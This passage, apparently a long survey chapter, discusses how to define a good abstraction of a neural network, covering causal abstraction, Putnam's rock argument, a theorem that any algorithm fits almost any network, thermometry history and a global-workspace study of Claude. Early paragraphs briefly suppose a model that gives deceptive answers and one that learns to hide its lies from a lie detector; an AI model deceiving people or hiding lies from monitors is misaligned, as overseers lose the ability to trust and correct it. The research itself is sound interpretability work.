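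A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* objects that no person could hold all the detail of a large network in their head, and that even a perfect answer to one question would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that could overturn it. If the aim is only to give more reliable answers than simple methods do, the commenter sees little difference between ambitious interpretability and pragmatic research. Another reader defends the distinction, arguing that training a model until a lie detector stops reacting may teach it to hide its lies better, whereas someone who understood the cause of the lying could correct it directly.

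Both of Gao's reasons are practical, despite his ambition. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), another response to the DeepMind team, makes the clearest case for understanding as an end in itself. Bau accepts detecting deception as one purpose of interpretability, and thinks helping people learn from what AI systems know is even more important. But he also wants to find out what thinking is, now that people have a second example of it that they can take apart. He recalls that Venetian glassmakers were selling spectacles long before Galileo pointed a telescope at the sky, and that Galileo had no practical reason to do so. After a reader objected, Bau added that Galileo was already working on the major questions of his day, so the story now supports curiosity about important questions more than undirected exploration. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should work this way, but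 thinks the field already has plenty of them.

### A definition with a free variable

Pragmatism suggests a definition of a good abstraction: an abstraction A of a network N is good for a purpose P to the extent that using A helps someone achieve P. Its dependence on P does not disqualify it as a definition, since many respectable definitions contain a free variable. Speed, for example, is always relative to a frame of reference.

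In the landmark model, which account is better can depend on P. One account treats every wrong answer as a guess, so it misses both deceptive answers. Suppose another account catches both but also raises 20 false alarms. If the penalty is 1 for a false alarm and c for a missed deception, the first account's total penalty is 2c and the second's is 20. The second account is therefore better if c is more than 10 and worse if c is less.

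In practice, specifying P means stating the relevant inputs, the questions the account must help answer, how serious each kind of error is, and how much time and knowledge the user has. The approximate version of causal abstraction and Weisberg's formula leave similar choices open. A purpose can supply the missing values, so these formal standards are compatible with the pragmatist definition.

The definition rules out almost nothing until someone specifies a purpose, since even a lookup table of a network's answers is a good account for someone who only wants to reproduce them. Once the purpose is specified, the definition can rule out many accounts, and people with different interests can agree on which ones are good for that purpose.

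This view is least helpful to someone who, like Bau, wants to know how a network works. For that purpose, a good abstraction is one that helps people find out how the network works, which only restates the original question. They must then rely mostly on Potochnik's requirement that the pattern be present in the network, and checking that requires the same interventions that causal abstraction uses.

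## The argument that no general definition is available

A general definition of a good abstraction would have to settle what earlier proposals leave open, such as which purpose an account serves and which translations it may use. Erik Jenner, one of the three critics of Wentworth's programme, set out to find such a definition in *Research agenda* (2023). He wanted a framework that would list every abstraction of a computation and identify the most useful ones for a given purpose, such as detecting deception. He considered computations of all kinds, partly because programs and circuits would give him more examples for testing a theory.

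### Simplifying before or after a step

Jenner describes a computation as a set of memory states and a rule, f, that turns each state into the next. An abstraction is a function A that throws away some of the information in a state. It is consistent with the computation if there is a simplified rule, f′, such that

A(f(m)) = f′(A(m))

for every state m. One can carry out a step and then simplify, or simplify and then carry out the simplified step, and the result is the same. Mathematicians draw this condition as a square of arrows and say that the diagram commutes. Causal abstraction has the same form, with interventions in place of steps.

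Suppose a program holds one whole number and adds 7 to it at every step. The last digit is a consistent abstraction of this program. The program goes from 25 to 32, which ends in 2, and adding 7 to just the last digit of 25 gives 12, which also ends in 2. The number of digits is not a consistent abstraction. The program goes from 1 to 8 but from 5 to 12, so a one-digit number sometimes gains a digit and sometimes doesn't, and the number of digits alone isn't enough to predict which.

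Checking consistency can reveal how a circuit works as well as what it outputs. One of Jenner's examples is a circuit that checks whether all its inputs are 1, using only AND gates, which output 1 only if both their inputs are 1. At each step, one can ask whether all the values not yet used by a gate are 1. In this circuit, the answer stays the same from start to finish, however the gates are arranged. In a circuit with a NOT gate, which turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, the answer changes at that gate on some inputs. The description "a tree of AND gates" is therefore consistent with the first circuit but not the second, even if both always give the same output.

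As with informational closure, the original computation passes, and so does an abstraction that puts every state into a single category, though both are useless. Jenner rules out the original computation by requiring the abstraction to be as small as possible, under some measure of size or complexity. To rule out the single-category abstraction, Jenner also requires that the abstraction help predict the aspects of the output that its user cares about.

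Jenner thinks these requirements, together with consistency, might be enough, but admits that their vagueness hides much of the difficulty. He doesn't say how to measure size, which is also the unsolved problem for the view that a good abstraction is a short description. He also doesn't say which aspects of the output matter, a choice pragmatists leave to the user.

A version of the problem does have an exact solution. One abstraction counts as smaller than another if it can be worked out from the other. Among the consistent abstractions that retain a chosen piece of information, there is always exactly one smallest. It groups two states together if that information is the same for both now and at every later step. For the program that adds 7, if the chosen information is whether the number has passed 99, the smallest consistent abstraction records how many steps remain until the number passes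 99. This sorts all the whole numbers into 16 groups.

Jenner doesn't consider this important progress. The definition allows no inconsistency, however tiny, even if allowing one would make the abstraction simpler, so in practice it would often return the full computation. In a network where almost every activation slightly affects the output, nearly every state would need its own group.

### Whether one framework can recommend the best abstraction

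Jenner expects almost every abstraction used on real networks to be "leaky", or slightly inconsistent, and he planned to extend the framework to cover them. Charlie Steiner, a commenter on the post, thought the leaks should be the main subject. He guessed that a safety result that helps only when the diagrams commute has a 20 per cent chance of being useful, and that it probably leaves 90 per cent of the work undone. Jenner replied that many of the problems, such as how to find consistent abstractions efficiently, already arise in the exact case, and that their solutions may carry over.

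Steiner was also sceptical of "magic bullets". He expects most problems about abstraction to have several solutions, each generalising only a little. Jenner asked whether he meant that there is no single good framework, or that most situations have no single best abstraction. Jenner was hopeful about a single framework, but he accepted that a computation often has many reasonable abstractions and that the best one depends on what it is used for. Steiner answered that the two questions become connected once a framework is specific enough to recommend particular abstractions, because if several abstractions are acceptable, so are several frameworks that recommend different ones.

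Steiner agreed that stating a purpose narrows the choice a great deal, but said that a statement of what we want is itself an abstraction with more than one acceptable version. This is a problem for the pragmatists' definition. In the example of the landmark model, the user looking for deception counted two answers as deceptive because the model's activations contained the right answer. Another user might also count answers that are true but misleading. Both could describe their purpose as "detecting deception" and still need different accounts of the network. The framework can't resolve this difference, though the users can by agreeing on which cases count as deception.

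Steiner had met similar trouble in his own attempt at a formal theory. His *Hierarchical planning* describes a planner that switches between simplified models of the world. To get groceries, it first plans in terms such as "go to the store", then works out the details in terms such as "put on my shoes". He later found this too rigid, because each abstract action leads to only a single, more detailed description. He also thought it might have the opposite fault of being too disconnected, since different abstract actions may lead to entirely different detailed descriptions. There are too many of these descriptions to learn one by one, so the planner would have to learn how to generate them.

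### Rocks and walls that run programs

Philosophers faced a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a physical object to run a program. An early answer was that the object's states must correspond to the program's states, so that when the program changes state, the object makes the corresponding change. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that by this standard an ordinary rock runs every program of a simple kind.

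Suppose a program alternates between states A and B for six minutes. A rock's exact physical state is different in each minute, because its surroundings constantly warm, cool and jostle it. Number these states 1 to 6. Let "A" mean that the rock is in state 1, 3 or 5, and let "B" mean that it is in state 2, 4 or 6. The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, as the program does. Other groupings would match any other sequence of the same length. Putnam was arguing against the view that running the right program is what gives something a mind, which cannot be true if everything runs every such program.

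John Searle made a similar claim in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). He suggested that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He accepted that a stricter definition that took account of causal relations between states might block this result, but he still held that whether something computes depends on an observer's interpretation.

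David Chalmers objected in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that Putnam's grouping describes only what the rock happened to do. An object runs a program only if it would also have followed the program from other starting points and on other inputs. The three-gate circuit for hierarchical equality has 16 possible inputs, and Putnam's grouping can match the rock's history to a run on at most one of them.

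Chalmers found that this requirement is not enough for programs that take no input. An object with a reliable clock and a dial with enough settings can satisfy it for any such program, because the dial setting can stand for the starting state and the clock for the steps since then. He therefore also required the object to have separate parts, one for each component of the program's state, that affect one another as the program's rules demand. A rock has no such parts. An object that runs the three-gate circuit needs one part for each comparison, and changing either part must change the final answer as the circuit specifies.

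Geiger, Harding and Icard call this reply compelling, and their account of implementation makes Chalmers's causal requirement precise. But causal structure blocks the triviality arguments only if there is a limit on what counts as a part. Chalmers had separate regions of a physical system in mind, but a variable in a neural network is often spread across many units, so Geiger, Harding and Icard allow a translation to define new parts.

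### A part with no effects

The result can be strange, as in M*, the second circuit that Geiger, Harding and Icard describe. M* stores the first comparison and the final answer. Its output copies the stored answer, and nothing in the circuit uses the comparison.

On the input (0, 0, 0, 1), the stored values are 1 and 0, and the output is 0, meaning "different". Setting the first stored value to 0 leaves the output at 0, but setting the first comparison to 0 in the three-gate algorithm changes the answer to 1, because both comparisons are then 0 and so agree.

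The translation removes this conflict, because it counts the second comparison as 1 only if the two stored values are equal. On this input they aren't, so the second comparison is 0. To set the first comparison to 0 and leave the second at 0, the experimenter must now make the stored values unequal by setting them to 0 and 1. The output is then 1, which matches the algorithm, but only because the experimenter wrote the answer into the circuit.

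Anyone who denies that M* implements the algorithm needs a rule that excludes this translation. Permitting only rotations would exclude it. After a rotation, the stored answer, which the output copies, is a weighted sum of the new coordinates. If each coordinate carried one comparison, the output would be a number determined by the first comparison plus a number determined by the second. No such sum can be 1 whenever the comparisons agree and 0 whenever they differ.

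### Any algorithm for almost any network

Denis Sutter, Julian Minder, Thomas Hofmann and Tiago Pimentel investigated in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* what happens without such a rule. They proved that any algorithm is a causal abstraction of any network, provided that five assumptions hold:

1. There is a list, possibly endless, that contains every input. This is true of texts and digital images.
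2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so every layer preserves all the information about the input.
3. In every layer, for each possible answer, some setting of the activations makes the network give that answer.
4. The network has room for the algorithm. Each of the algorithm's variables can have a neuron of its own, in the right order, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
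5. The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interchange interventions, including swaps built from the results of other swaps. It lets the alignment map for each layer be any reversible function.

The hierarchical equality task, with its 16 possible inputs, shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a network solves the task, and someone wants to prove that one of its layers contains the first comparison. The translation turns the layer's activations into two coordinates, one for the result of the first comparison and one for which of the 16 inputs the network received. The translation can compute both because every input produces different activations.

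On the base (0, 0, 0, 1), the coordinates are "match" and "(0, 0, 0, 1)". Copying the first coordinate from the source (1, 0, 0, 0) changes them to "no match" and "(0, 0, 0, 1)". No input produces this combination, since the first pair in (0, 0, 0, 1) matches. The translation must map the combination back to activations, but the definition doesn't specify which ones. The algorithm predicts "same", so the translation can use activations that make the network output "same", which exist by the third assumption. It can handle the other 15 impossible combinations in the same way, using different activations for each so that it stays reversible.

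The network and the algorithm now agree after every swap, even if the network never compared the first pair. The translation did the comparison and then selected the answer. The same trick works for the algorithm that carries the first object forward. The full proof extends it to algorithms with many variables by going through the network layer by layer and using the spare neurons to record earlier swaps.

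Putnam grouped the states of a rock after the fact to fit a program, and this translation assigns the network's states in a similar way. But Chalmers's objection about other inputs doesn't apply, because the translation gives the right answer for every combination of base and source. Each of the algorithm's variables also has its own coordinate, so the variables have separate parts.

Sutter and colleagues argue that their assumptions are realistic. They prove that the second assumption almost certainly holds for an untrained transformer, ignoring rounding. The third can fail in theory when a language model has far more possible words than dimensions, but earlier research suggests that real models can still produce every word.

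The second assumption excludes some networks, including the one that Geiger, Harding and Icard built by hand, whose first layer erases the difference between (0, 0) and (1, 1). Suppose someone claims that the network follows an algorithm that stores the first object's identity in this layer. According to the algorithm, copying that identity from the source input (1, 1, 0, 0) into a run on the base input (0, 0, 0, 0) should produce "different", because the first object is now 1 and the second is still 0. But the layer is in the same state on both inputs, so copying any part of it changes nothing and the network still answers "same". The claim therefore fails under every translation. Causal abstraction can rule out some algorithms without any limit on translations, but only when a network has discarded information that the algorithm needs.

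### Perfect scores from untrained models

The theorem shows only that a suitable translation exists. Sutter and colleagues call this translation a form of extreme overfitting, because constructing it requires complete knowledge of the network and the algorithm. They tested whether a search would find such translations in practice by repeating the distributed alignment search of Geiger, Wu and colleagues with three kinds of alignment map. The simplest used the network's own units, the next used rotations or reflections, and the most powerful was a second neural network designed to be reversible.

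For hierarchical equality, they used a trained network with three layers of 16 units. With linear maps, the algorithm that makes both comparisons scored much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, as did the algorithm that makes only the first comparison. Researchers would normally infer that the comparisons happen early. With the non-linear map, both algorithms scored almost perfectly in every layer, so researchers could no longer use the scores to infer where the comparisons happen.

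The algorithm that carries the first object forward scored near 50 per cent with all three kinds of map, about what guessing would give. This seems to contradict the theorem, but Sutter and colleagues found signs that the network does preserve the first object's identity. They suspect that their reversible network was too small to use that information. If so, the low score reflects the limits of the search rather than a property of the network.

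They then tried the same search on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing. With the most powerful map, the algorithm that makes both comparisons reached an interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) of over 80 per cent. Simpler maps did worse at first and gradually improved as the network trained.

A second set of experiments used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released copies from many stages of training. The models had to complete a sentence with the right name. After reading that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned. The algorithm then outputs the other person's name.

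Sutter and colleagues tested models with 31 million to 410 million weights, and only those with at least 160 million learned the task. But with the non-linear map, the algorithm matched untrained models of every size almost perfectly, with an IIA of up to 100 per cent. It also matched the trained models that had failed to learn the task, though less well.

The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of its training. A map with eight layers gave nearly perfect scores at every stage, including before training began. Maps with one or two layers eventually reached perfect scores, while a linear map came close only when the model was fully trained.

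These results don't exactly illustrate the theorem. It assumes that the network solves the task, which an untrained model doesn't, so only the experiments support the claim about untrained models. An untrained model also doesn't satisfy the definition of causal abstraction, which requires the network and the algorithm to agree when nobody intervenes. A model can score 100 per cent on swaps and still give wrong answers on ordinary inputs, which anyone who also checked those answers would notice.

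That check doesn't help when the model does solve the task. If a search can make a random network appear to follow an algorithm, it could do the same for a trained network that gets the right answers in a different way. This worry is more serious because researchers mostly study models that can already do the task.

### Linear maps as a restriction

The usual way to prevent this is to permit only linear maps. The justification is the linear representation hypothesis. If it is true, a linear map is enough to recover whatever the network stores, and a more complicated map only adds ways to produce a spurious match.

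However, the hypothesis is a claim about networks, not part of the definition of causal abstraction. Evidence on it is mixed. Sutter and colleagues cite findings that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. They also cite a clarification by Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn, who define a linear representation as one whose features add together and scale, and who allow a feature to have several dimensions. Under this definition, a circle that lies in a plane need not be a counterexample, though it would be one if the hypothesis required each concept to have a single direction.

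Sutter and colleagues describe the resulting choice as a dilemma. A researcher who permits only linear maps may miss what a network stores in other ways, while one who permits every map will find any algorithm. Using causal abstraction to test the linear hypothesis doesn't resolve this, because the researcher must decide which maps to permit before running the test. The linear map's score on the largest Pythia model rose roughly in step with the model's ability, and Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to favour the hypothesis, though they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument. The linear map's score also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

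A compromise would be to permit complicated maps but penalise their complexity. Researchers had a similar debate about probes, which are small models trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn to compute the property instead of reading it. Proposed remedies included checking how easily a probe memorises arbitrary labels, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and counting the bits needed to describe it. According to Sutter and colleagues, the debate was never resolved.

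Counting bits would penalise the table of impossible combinations, which has 16 entries for four objects that can be 0 or 1, and more than a million for 20 such objects. But the number of bits depends on the language used to describe the maps. A language that describes rotations in few bits already favours the linear hypothesis, so choosing a language still means deciding which maps to favour. Sutter and colleagues recommend that researchers decide case by case, and use linear maps when they have reason to think that the features they want are linear.

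### Hard to define or impossible to define

None of these arguments proves that a general definition is impossible. The theorem shows that one definition rules out almost nothing when it permits every reversible translation. If it permits only rotations, it does distinguish between algorithms, as the search on Alpaca did. But nobody has given a reason to think that rotations, or any other fixed set of translations, are right for all networks.

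An impossibility proof would have to list the requirements for an acceptable definition and show that no definition can meet them all. Kenneth Arrow proved a result of this kind about voting rules in 1951. For neural networks, the list might require a definition to recognise every way in which networks store information, and to reject translations that perform the algorithm's computation themselves. These requirements may conflict, because the same translation can decode variables that one network stores but compute them itself when applied to a network that doesn't store them in that form. A fixed list of permitted translations, chosen without looking at the network, will therefore probably be too strict for some networks and too loose for others.

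But the theorem leaves room for further attempts, because a definition need not use a fixed list. It could permit only translations that match how the network's later layers use the information. In M*, the later step copies the second stored value and ignores the first, so this rule would reject a translation that compares the two. The rule would be difficult to state precisely for a large network, and it might fail in other cases.

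Steiner's objection also does not show that defining a good abstraction is impossible. He expects problems to have several solutions, which suggests several good definitions, each with limited uses. Jenner took seriously the possibility that the concept is messy and has no neat theory, but he pointed out that people once had only vague ideas of information, causality and symmetry, and that formal versions of these became useful before anyone fully understood them. He proposed judging a definition by whether it includes the abstractions people already recognise as good and excludes nonsensical ones. One could also write a program, convert it into a transformer with a tool called Tracr, and check whether the definition recovers the program's structure.

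An exact definition might still be of little practical use. Kolmogorov complexity is exactly defined, but no program can compute it in general. Jenner allows that researchers might likewise be able to define a good abstraction but have no efficient method that always finds one.

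## The reply that partial criteria are enough for research

Researchers can often reject a bad account of a network without a definition of a good one. For example, the first layer of the hand-built network for hierarchical equality discards the first object's identity, so an account in which that layer stores the identity is wrong under any definition.

An operational criterion is a test that someone can run without claiming to define the thing tested. Defenders of such criteria say that a field can progress if it has several of these tests, bad accounts fail at least one, and the results can also show that a test is faulty. A definition may come later, once people know which accounts pass the tests, or not at all.

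### Thermometers before thermodynamics

The philosopher Hasok Chang describes a precedent in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). People used thermometers for well over a century before anyone could define temperature. A mercury thermometer is accurate only if mercury expands by the same amount for every degree. Checking this requires knowing the true temperature, which requires an accurate thermometer. Thermometers filled with different liquids also gave different readings. When a mercury thermometer read 50, halfway between the freezing and boiling points of water, one filled with alcohol read about 44 and one filled with water about 26.

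Even the boiling point was uncertain, because water can boil at slightly different temperatures in different vessels. In 1777 a committee of the Royal Society recommended placing the thermometer in the steam, where the temperature was steadier. The committee didn't need to know the temperature of the steam to discover that it was steadier, since a thermometer with no numbers on it can show whether the temperature stays the same.

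In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to compare thermometers without knowing the true temperature. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed because those made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed closely, even when they held different amounts of air. This gave physicists a reason to stop relying on mercury for precise work, though it didn't prove that air thermometers were right. When William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature using thermodynamics, air thermometers turned out to be close to his definition.

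The parallel with neural networks is weak in some respects. Thermometers mostly agreed about which of two things was hotter, whereas one account of a network may be simpler and another more accurate. The thermometer readings also turned out to reflect a single quantity, while pragmatists doubt that a network has a single best abstraction. Agreement was better evidence for Regnault, too, because nobody could adjust an air thermometer afterwards to give the desired reading, but a search can adjust an alignment map until almost any algorithm fits. Partial criteria for networks therefore have to limit that freedom, and researchers have proposed several ways to do it.

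### Prediction beyond the observed cases

Geiger, Harding and Icard keep their definition of implementation despite the theorem that any algorithm fits almost any network, because the definition meets Woodward's conditions for a causal explanation. For every change to the algorithm, some operation on the network has the predicted result, and a researcher can change one variable without changing the others. Excluding strange translations would require a further theory, such as a theory of which properties are natural.

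They also compare the triviality theorem with results that people usually welcome, which show that any agent that behaves a certain way must contain a certain internal structure. On this reading, the theorem is a recipe for controlling a network in the algorithm's terms, though one that may be impossible to follow in practice.

But Geiger, Harding and Icard don't think that every true claim about implementation explains much. If someone wanted to explain only a fixed list of answers from one network at one moment, they doubt that one could ask for more than implementation. People almost never want only that, for three reasons:

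- They see a small sample of what a system does and want to know what it would do elsewhere.
- They want to predict how it will behave after further training.
- A task is usually open-ended, and nobody has listed all its instances or defined it exactly.

Suppose a child solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces. If she uses the three-gate algorithm and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If she fails, she was at best detecting whether faces were the same, and the algorithm doesn't describe her ability in general.

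The same test is hard for an artificial translation to pass. The translation that makes any algorithm fit a network on 16 inputs is a table of those inputs and the impossible combinations of them. If each object can also have the value 2, there are 81 inputs and 6,561 pairs of base and source, of which the table covers only 256. Extending the table would require first finding out which activations produce the required answers on the new pairs. A translation that reads a variable the network uses might work on the new pairs unchanged, as the rotation found in Alpaca did on new inputs.

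This reply gives researchers a reason to prefer some maps without requiring one fixed list of criteria for all networks. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the right restrictions to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks. They also expect simple algorithms to predict well, because a system that has to generalise from limited examples may find the same short solution that people use to describe the task. Predicting new cases is still only a partial criterion, because it doesn't specify how different those cases must be. A map that works for new prices in dollars may fail for prices in lira, and how much that matters depends on what the user wants to predict.

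### A list of explanatory virtues

*Evaluating Explanations* uses many criteria at once to choose between two explanations that already meet the four conditions Ayonrinde and Jaburi set out in a companion paper. These criteria are virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They come from Bayesian statistics, the philosophers Thomas Kuhn, Karl Popper and Carl Hempel, and the physicist David Deutsch.

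| Virtue | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The account makes the existing data probable |
| Precision | Its predictions are definite and rule a lot out |
| Prior probability | It fits background knowledge |
| Descriptiveness and power | It explains observations one at a time, in the existing data and in the data it predicts |
| Co-explanation and unification | It connects several observations, in the existing data and in the data it predicts |
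| Consistency | It contains no contradiction |
| Simplicity | It has few entities, a short description or a short program |
| Fruitfulness | It makes later data probable |
| Falsifiability | Evidence could show it to be wrong |
| Being hard to vary | No small change improves the balance of accuracy and complexity |
| Lawfulness | It appeals to general principles about networks |

Most of these have formulas. For example, the co-explanation of an account E is

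log₂ [P(all the data | E) ÷ the product of P(each observation | E)].

Suppose that, under E, a network is equally likely to get a question and its paraphrase both right or both wrong, and that it gets both right. Each correct answer has probability 1/2 on its own, so the product is 1/4. Together they have probability 1/2, which is twice the product, so the co-explanation is 1 bit.

An account E is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of log P(data | E) minus the complexity of E. When complexity is measured in bits, this quantity is the negative of the total description length, so an account is hard to vary if no small edit would reduce that length.

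*Evaluating Explanations* rates methods by how well each takes the listed virtues into account. Researchers judge sparse autoencoders mainly on accuracy and simplicity. They earn some credit for co-explanation, because one dictionary serves all the activations in a layer. But their explanations are easy to vary. Researchers can enlarge the dictionary or allow more entries per activation without a clear reason, and some entries improve the reconstruction while hardly affecting the network's output. Measuring simplicity by description length, instead of by the number of active entries, gives some guidance on when to stop enlarging the dictionary.

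Circuits do well on falsifiability and accuracy under intervention but badly on unification, because researchers tend to study one circuit at a time even when two related tasks share components. Researchers also have few general principles for predicting which circuits a network will contain. Compact proofs do best, since they measure both accuracy and simplicity directly and usually need a causal account to give a useful guarantee.

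These ratings are judgements made with a rubric, so two careful people could disagree about them. Simplicity is especially hard to rate. *Evaluating Explanations* counts it among the three most important virtues, with fruitfulness and being hard to vary, but leaves open how it should be measured.

### A limit on maps from neuroscience

Neuroscientists have proposed using experiments to find the limit on maps. Brains differ between individuals, so anyone who compares an artificial network with the visual cortex has to allow for some mismatch. Cao and Yamins (2021) proposed in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* that maps from a model to a brain should follow the same principles as maps from one brain to another.

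Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, turn this into a definition. The inter-animal transform class is the smallest set of functions that maps responses between animals of a population as accurately as possible. A model resembles the brain to the extent that these functions map responses between the model and an animal as accurately as they do between two animals. The comparison runs in both directions because a model might predict everything in the brain and still contain features that the brain lacks.

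They first tested several classes of function on copies of an image-recognition network trained from different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training data. A good class should match the same layer in two copies and still keep different layers apart. For each layer, let a be its average dissimilarity to the same layer in other copies, and b its average dissimilarity to the other layers. The score is

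(b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b.

In an invented example, a is 0.1 and b is 0.5, so the score is 0.8. A map too strict to match the copies might raise a to 0.4, which would lower the score to 0.2. A map flexible enough to match anything might lower b to 0.2, which would lower the score to 0.5.

Linear maps matched the copies only moderately well. Thobani and colleagues found that the activation function, which each unit applies to its summed input, was distorting a relation that had been close to linear. They therefore undid the function, applied a linear map, and applied the function again. This method, which they call zippering, was nearly as accurate as a seven-layer network fitted to a million examples, and it kept the layers more distinct. Matching units individually was less accurate and kept the layers less distinct.

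The results in mice and people were similar but less clear. An approximate version of zippering again predicted responses best in recordings from 31 mice. For brain scans of people, however, ordinary linear maps did best, perhaps because the scans were too coarse to show the effect of single neurons' activation functions.

To use this limit in interpretability, researchers could train a network from several seeds, find the smallest class of maps that matches the copies to one another, and allow only that class when they look for an algorithm. They couldn't loosen the limit to suit a favourite algorithm, because they would set it without using the algorithm. The limit would probably exclude the translations behind the triviality theorem, since matching the image networks didn't require such flexible maps.

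An algorithm's variables are not activations, so researchers would first have to express the algorithm as a network, perhaps with a tool such as Tracr. The copies might also solve the task in different ways, and a class loose enough to match them could then fail to distinguish their algorithms. Training a large language model many times would be very expensive. Matching activations involves no interventions, so researchers would still need a causal test. Thobani and colleagues doubt that random seeds produce the kind of variation found among animals, but this worry is less serious here because seeds are a real source of variation among networks.

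### Testing for a workspace in Claude

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) relied on partial criteria throughout *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models. They asked whether a language model contains something like the workspace described by global workspace theory in neuroscience. The theory holds that most processing in the brain is unconscious and happens in specialised systems, while a small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where many systems can use it and the person can report it. There is no agreed definition of a workspace in a network, so the researchers tested for each of a list of signatures drawn from the theory. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

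They began with one signature of a workspace, that the model can put its contents into words. For each word or word fragment in Claude's vocabulary, they calculated which direction in a layer's activations makes the model more likely to produce that word at that point or later, averaged over 1,000 texts. Averaging separates a general readiness to mention something from its use in one particular sentence. They call this tool the Jacobian lens. The proposed workspace, or J-space, consists of combinations of these directions, each combining typically no more than 25.

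| Signature | Main test | Result, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Ask for a sport, then swap "soccer" for "rugby" in the activations | It says "rugby"; in 88% of such trials, the new item reached its top five answers |
| Control | Ask it to think about citrus fruit while copying an unrelated sentence | "Orange" tops the readout |
| Reasoning | Swap an unspoken step, such as "spider" for "ant" in a question about legs | The answer changes as predicted in 70% of trials |
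| Flexible use | Make the same swap in questions about different facts | 76 of 192 swaps work, or 101 at double strength |
| Selectivity | Swap "Spanish" for "French" after a Spanish passage | It names a French author but continues the passage in Spanish |
| Middle layers | Compare the directions across layers | The workspace runs from about 38% to 92% of the way through |
| Small capacity | Count the active directions | About 25 at once, with at most 10% of the variance |
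| Broadcast | Measure how strongly the next layer amplifies them | Up to about 10 times as much as random directions |

The first result is weak evidence on its own, since the lens picks out directions by their effect on words. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tested a rival explanation, that any direction representing a concept would work equally well. They found the model's representations of concepts by another method and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, but swapping it put the new item in the top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder.

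They made a similar comparison for questions that need an unspoken intermediate step. Swapping the part inside the J-space changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of trials, and swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent. When they held the relevant contents of the J-space fixed, swapping the remainder changed the answer as predicted in 6 per cent of trials, so most of its effect had come through the J-space.

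The selectivity test is harder to assess. After Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest J-space directions, Sonnet 4.5 still did well on multiple-choice questions and sentiment judgements but badly on multi-step reasoning and translation. They suggest one could define a task as automatic for a model if it doesn't need the J-space. The claim that automatic tasks bypass the workspace would then be true by definition, so the test is informative only for tasks classified beforehand.

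Some parts of the theory have no clear counterpart in the models. Gurnee and colleagues found no evidence of separate specialised systems, and information spreads through successive layers instead of through the feedback loops that the theory describes in the brain. Swapping number words often failed, either because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or because the lens misses them. The researchers claim that the models resemble the theory's workspace in function but only partly in structure. Nobody has specified how many signatures something needs to count as a workspace.

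Outside critics could still use the list. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the study was still changing in May and June, partly in response to their questions. Their involvement made it easier to find missing tests, but the changes also mean that the researchers had not fixed the whole study in advance.

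The workspace account also suggested a new experiment. If Claude reasons with things it might say, training it in what to say when interrupted should also affect what it does when it isn't interrupted. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect, and its behaviour improved in the same situations without the interruption. Removing the new contents from the J-space largely undid the improvement.

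### When the criteria conflict

Partial criteria can favour different accounts. Researchers usually want a circuit to reproduce the network's behaviour, include everything relevant and contain nothing unnecessary, but *Evaluating Explanations* notes that one circuit cannot always do all three. Researchers could weight the criteria, but that would amount to a general definition if the weights were fixed, or to the pragmatists' definition if they varied with the purpose.

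Counting how many criteria favour each account may not settle which is best. Suppose accuracy ranks three accounts A, B, C, simplicity ranks them B, C, A, and unification ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B on two criteria, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. The philosopher Samir Okasha argued in 2011 that Arrow's theorem about voting applies to choosing between scientific theories if each criterion provides only a ranking. The theorem wouldn't apply if researchers measured how much more accurate or simple one account is than another, but they would then have to decide how much accuracy a given amount of simplicity is worth.

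The best answer is that researchers can reject some accounts without a complete ranking. If an account fails an essential test, such as one of the four conditions set by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, they can reject it however well it does on other tests. Among the rest, they can reject any account if another is better on at least one criterion and no worse on the others. Suppose one circuit has 40 connections and reproduces 95 per cent of a network's answers, a second has 100 and reproduces 99 per cent, and a third has 120 and reproduces 94 per cent. The third is both larger and less accurate than either of the others, so researchers can reject it whatever their purpose, although they need to know the purpose to choose between the first two.

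A better method can also remove an apparent conflict between criteria. Neuroscientists had suspected that stricter maps distinguish mechanisms better but predict responses worse. In the image networks, zippering did both better than linear maps, so nobody had to decide which mattered more.

This answer brings back a smaller version of the definitional question, because someone must choose the criteria. Researchers can also reject fewer accounts when the list is longer. If they compared accounts on all the virtues at once, an account that was worse in nearly every respect would survive by being the best in a single respect. The method therefore works best with a few criteria, each with its own justification, as when Regnault rejected mercury because mercury thermometers disagreed with one another.

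## Whether one network has many equally good abstractions

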